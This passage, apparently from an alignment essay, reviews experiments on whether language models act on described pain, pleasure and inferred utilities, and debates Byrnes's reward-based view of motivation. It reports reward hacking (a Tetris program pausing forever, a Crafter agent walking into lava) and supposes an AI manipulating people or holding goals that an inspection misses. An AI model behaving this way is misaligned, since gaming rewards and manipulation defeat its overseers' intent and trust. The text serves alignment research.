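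GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ mostly chose 3 while the pain was mild and avoided 3 once the pain passed some threshold. Each extra point on the pain scale reduced the odds of choosing 3 by 80% for GPT-4o and 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. When the researchers offered pleasure for choosing 2 instead, GPT-4o gave up a point in its score for intense pleasure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept choosing 3.

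A description was therefore enough to change what these models chose, although they had no body to hurt. Keeling and colleagues suggest that some models represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. They don't treat the experiment as a test of whether models feel anything. One result favours this cautious reading, because it is hard to explain if the model was trying to avoid suffering. When the researchers described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided intense pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

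Models also respond to assigned priorities, but not precisely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were given personas with set priorities, their choices reflected the broad priorities more reliably than the exact balance between them. An instruction can change what a model pursues, but the model follows it less exactly than the shirt planner follows its formula.

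### Utilities that researchers infer from choices

Researchers can also work backwards from a model's choices to its utilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from the way a model gives a one-word answer. The model assigns each possible answer i a score uᵢ and picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + …]

Economists use the same formula to estimate people's utilities from their choices. If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. The scores produce the choice by construction, so saying that a model "maximises utility" in this sense is as uninformative as Byrnes's claim that people do whatever has positive valence. A more informative test is whether the scores stay the same when the situation changes. The models were fairly consistent about economic matters. But adding an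 option that was plainly worse than an existing one often changed the odds between the original options, which couldn't happen if each option had a fixed utility.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities inferred from a model's choices motivate anything besides those choices. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, so the preferences were consistent.

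Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model in the prompt that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the prize. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

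| Change to the prompt | Compared with | How often its writing won |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome as the prize | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to do the best possible work | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome as the prize | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Pleading with the models improved their writing, so they could write better, but they didn't do so for outcomes they had consistently chosen. They wrote no better when told it could save 1,000 lives than when told they were in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote made no difference on the essay task.

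This looks like a ranking that doesn't motivate, which is what Byrnes would expect of a judgement that reward has never made attractive. However, the last row shows that harmful outcomes did make the writing worse. For these, Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that companies had probably trained the models not to support. If that training explains the result, the only consequences that affected the models' work were ones they had already been trained to avoid. That would fit a reward-based view, but the experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm the explanation.

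Other results suggest that preferences sometimes do affect models' work. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences were reflected in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. Preferences may more easily influence whether a model continues a task than how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models, which might behave differently.

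None of this cleanly tests whether motivation needs reward, because training has already shaped what the models do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that they get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict human text. A person who watches someone act learns a fact about them, whereas a model that learns which word people write next will tend to write that word itself, without having to want to imitate anyone.

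To show how much pretraining contributes, Byrnes guesses at a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. It might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after several kinds of reinforcement learning. With these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases. Byrnes adds that reinforcement learning's share could grow if companies rely on it more.

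If he is right, a model may avoid a described pain because people who write about pain usually avoid it. Those people learned to avoid it by being hurt, so the model's choice would be indirectly grounded in primary reward, even though the model had never been rewarded for avoiding pain. Later training with rewards influences the model more directly. Whether a model acts on a stated utility or ignores it, its behaviour therefore can't show whether judgements motivate by themselves.

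### What a check of the value function could miss

The dispute affects where alignment researchers should look for an AI's goals. Suppose a company checks its AI for inner alignment in Byrnes's sense and finds that the value function agrees closely with reward across thousands of plans. If the AI works like Skade's keeper, the value function may contain little more than a positive weight on whatever plan a calculation favours. The company would know that the AI follows its calculation, but not what the calculation counts as utility. As with the woman who could help people in secret, more than one definition of utility may fit every reward so far.

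P-learning wouldn't reveal the definition, because it recovers an agent's predictions only when researchers already know the rewards. Skade's worry implies that the company should also examine what the AI believes it is trying to achieve, and test it with plans whose value depends on which definition the AI uses.

Byrnes thinks that this distracts from a more obvious danger. He thinks an AI could plan to kill people with all its parts working normally, because its value function favours results that are bad for them. The Crafter agent is a harmless example of reward leading to unintended behavior. It ended 69% of its 10,000 test games by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas starving would have reduced its health and therefore its reward. In 72% of these cases, the critic's estimate of future reward was negative just before the agent entered the lava. The critic seems to have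 been roughly right about the rewards, but the designers should have chosen different ones. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava.

Byrnes gives Skade the same answer he gave about the keeper, that reward determines what the agent finds attractive. He doesn't think an AI would come to share human values by learning about them. In his example, someone sees a man join a queue and get ice cream. She learns how to get ice cream, but she will want to join the queue only if she already likes ice cream. People also have social drives that make them want to fit in. An AI without such drives could understand kindness perfectly and use that understanding to manipulate people.

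He therefore wants to design a reward function that would make an AI value kindness and respect for norms for their own sake, as he thinks innate drives make most people do. Nobody knows how to write one, and an AI may satisfy the code of a reward function without doing what its programmers intended. For example, one program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

Byrnes makes a good case that the reward function deserves attention even if an AI reasons about utility. But Skade's check would still be needed with a better reward function, because an AI could extend what it learned to new situations in ways nobody intended. Byrnes lists this as one of the two main ways alignment can fail.

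The difficulty of the check would depend on the design. Anyone can read the formula in the shirt planner, but a goal that a neural network has learned is much harder to find. If an AI maximised whatever it currently believed to be good, an argument could also change its objective after the inspection, without any new reward or change in its value function.
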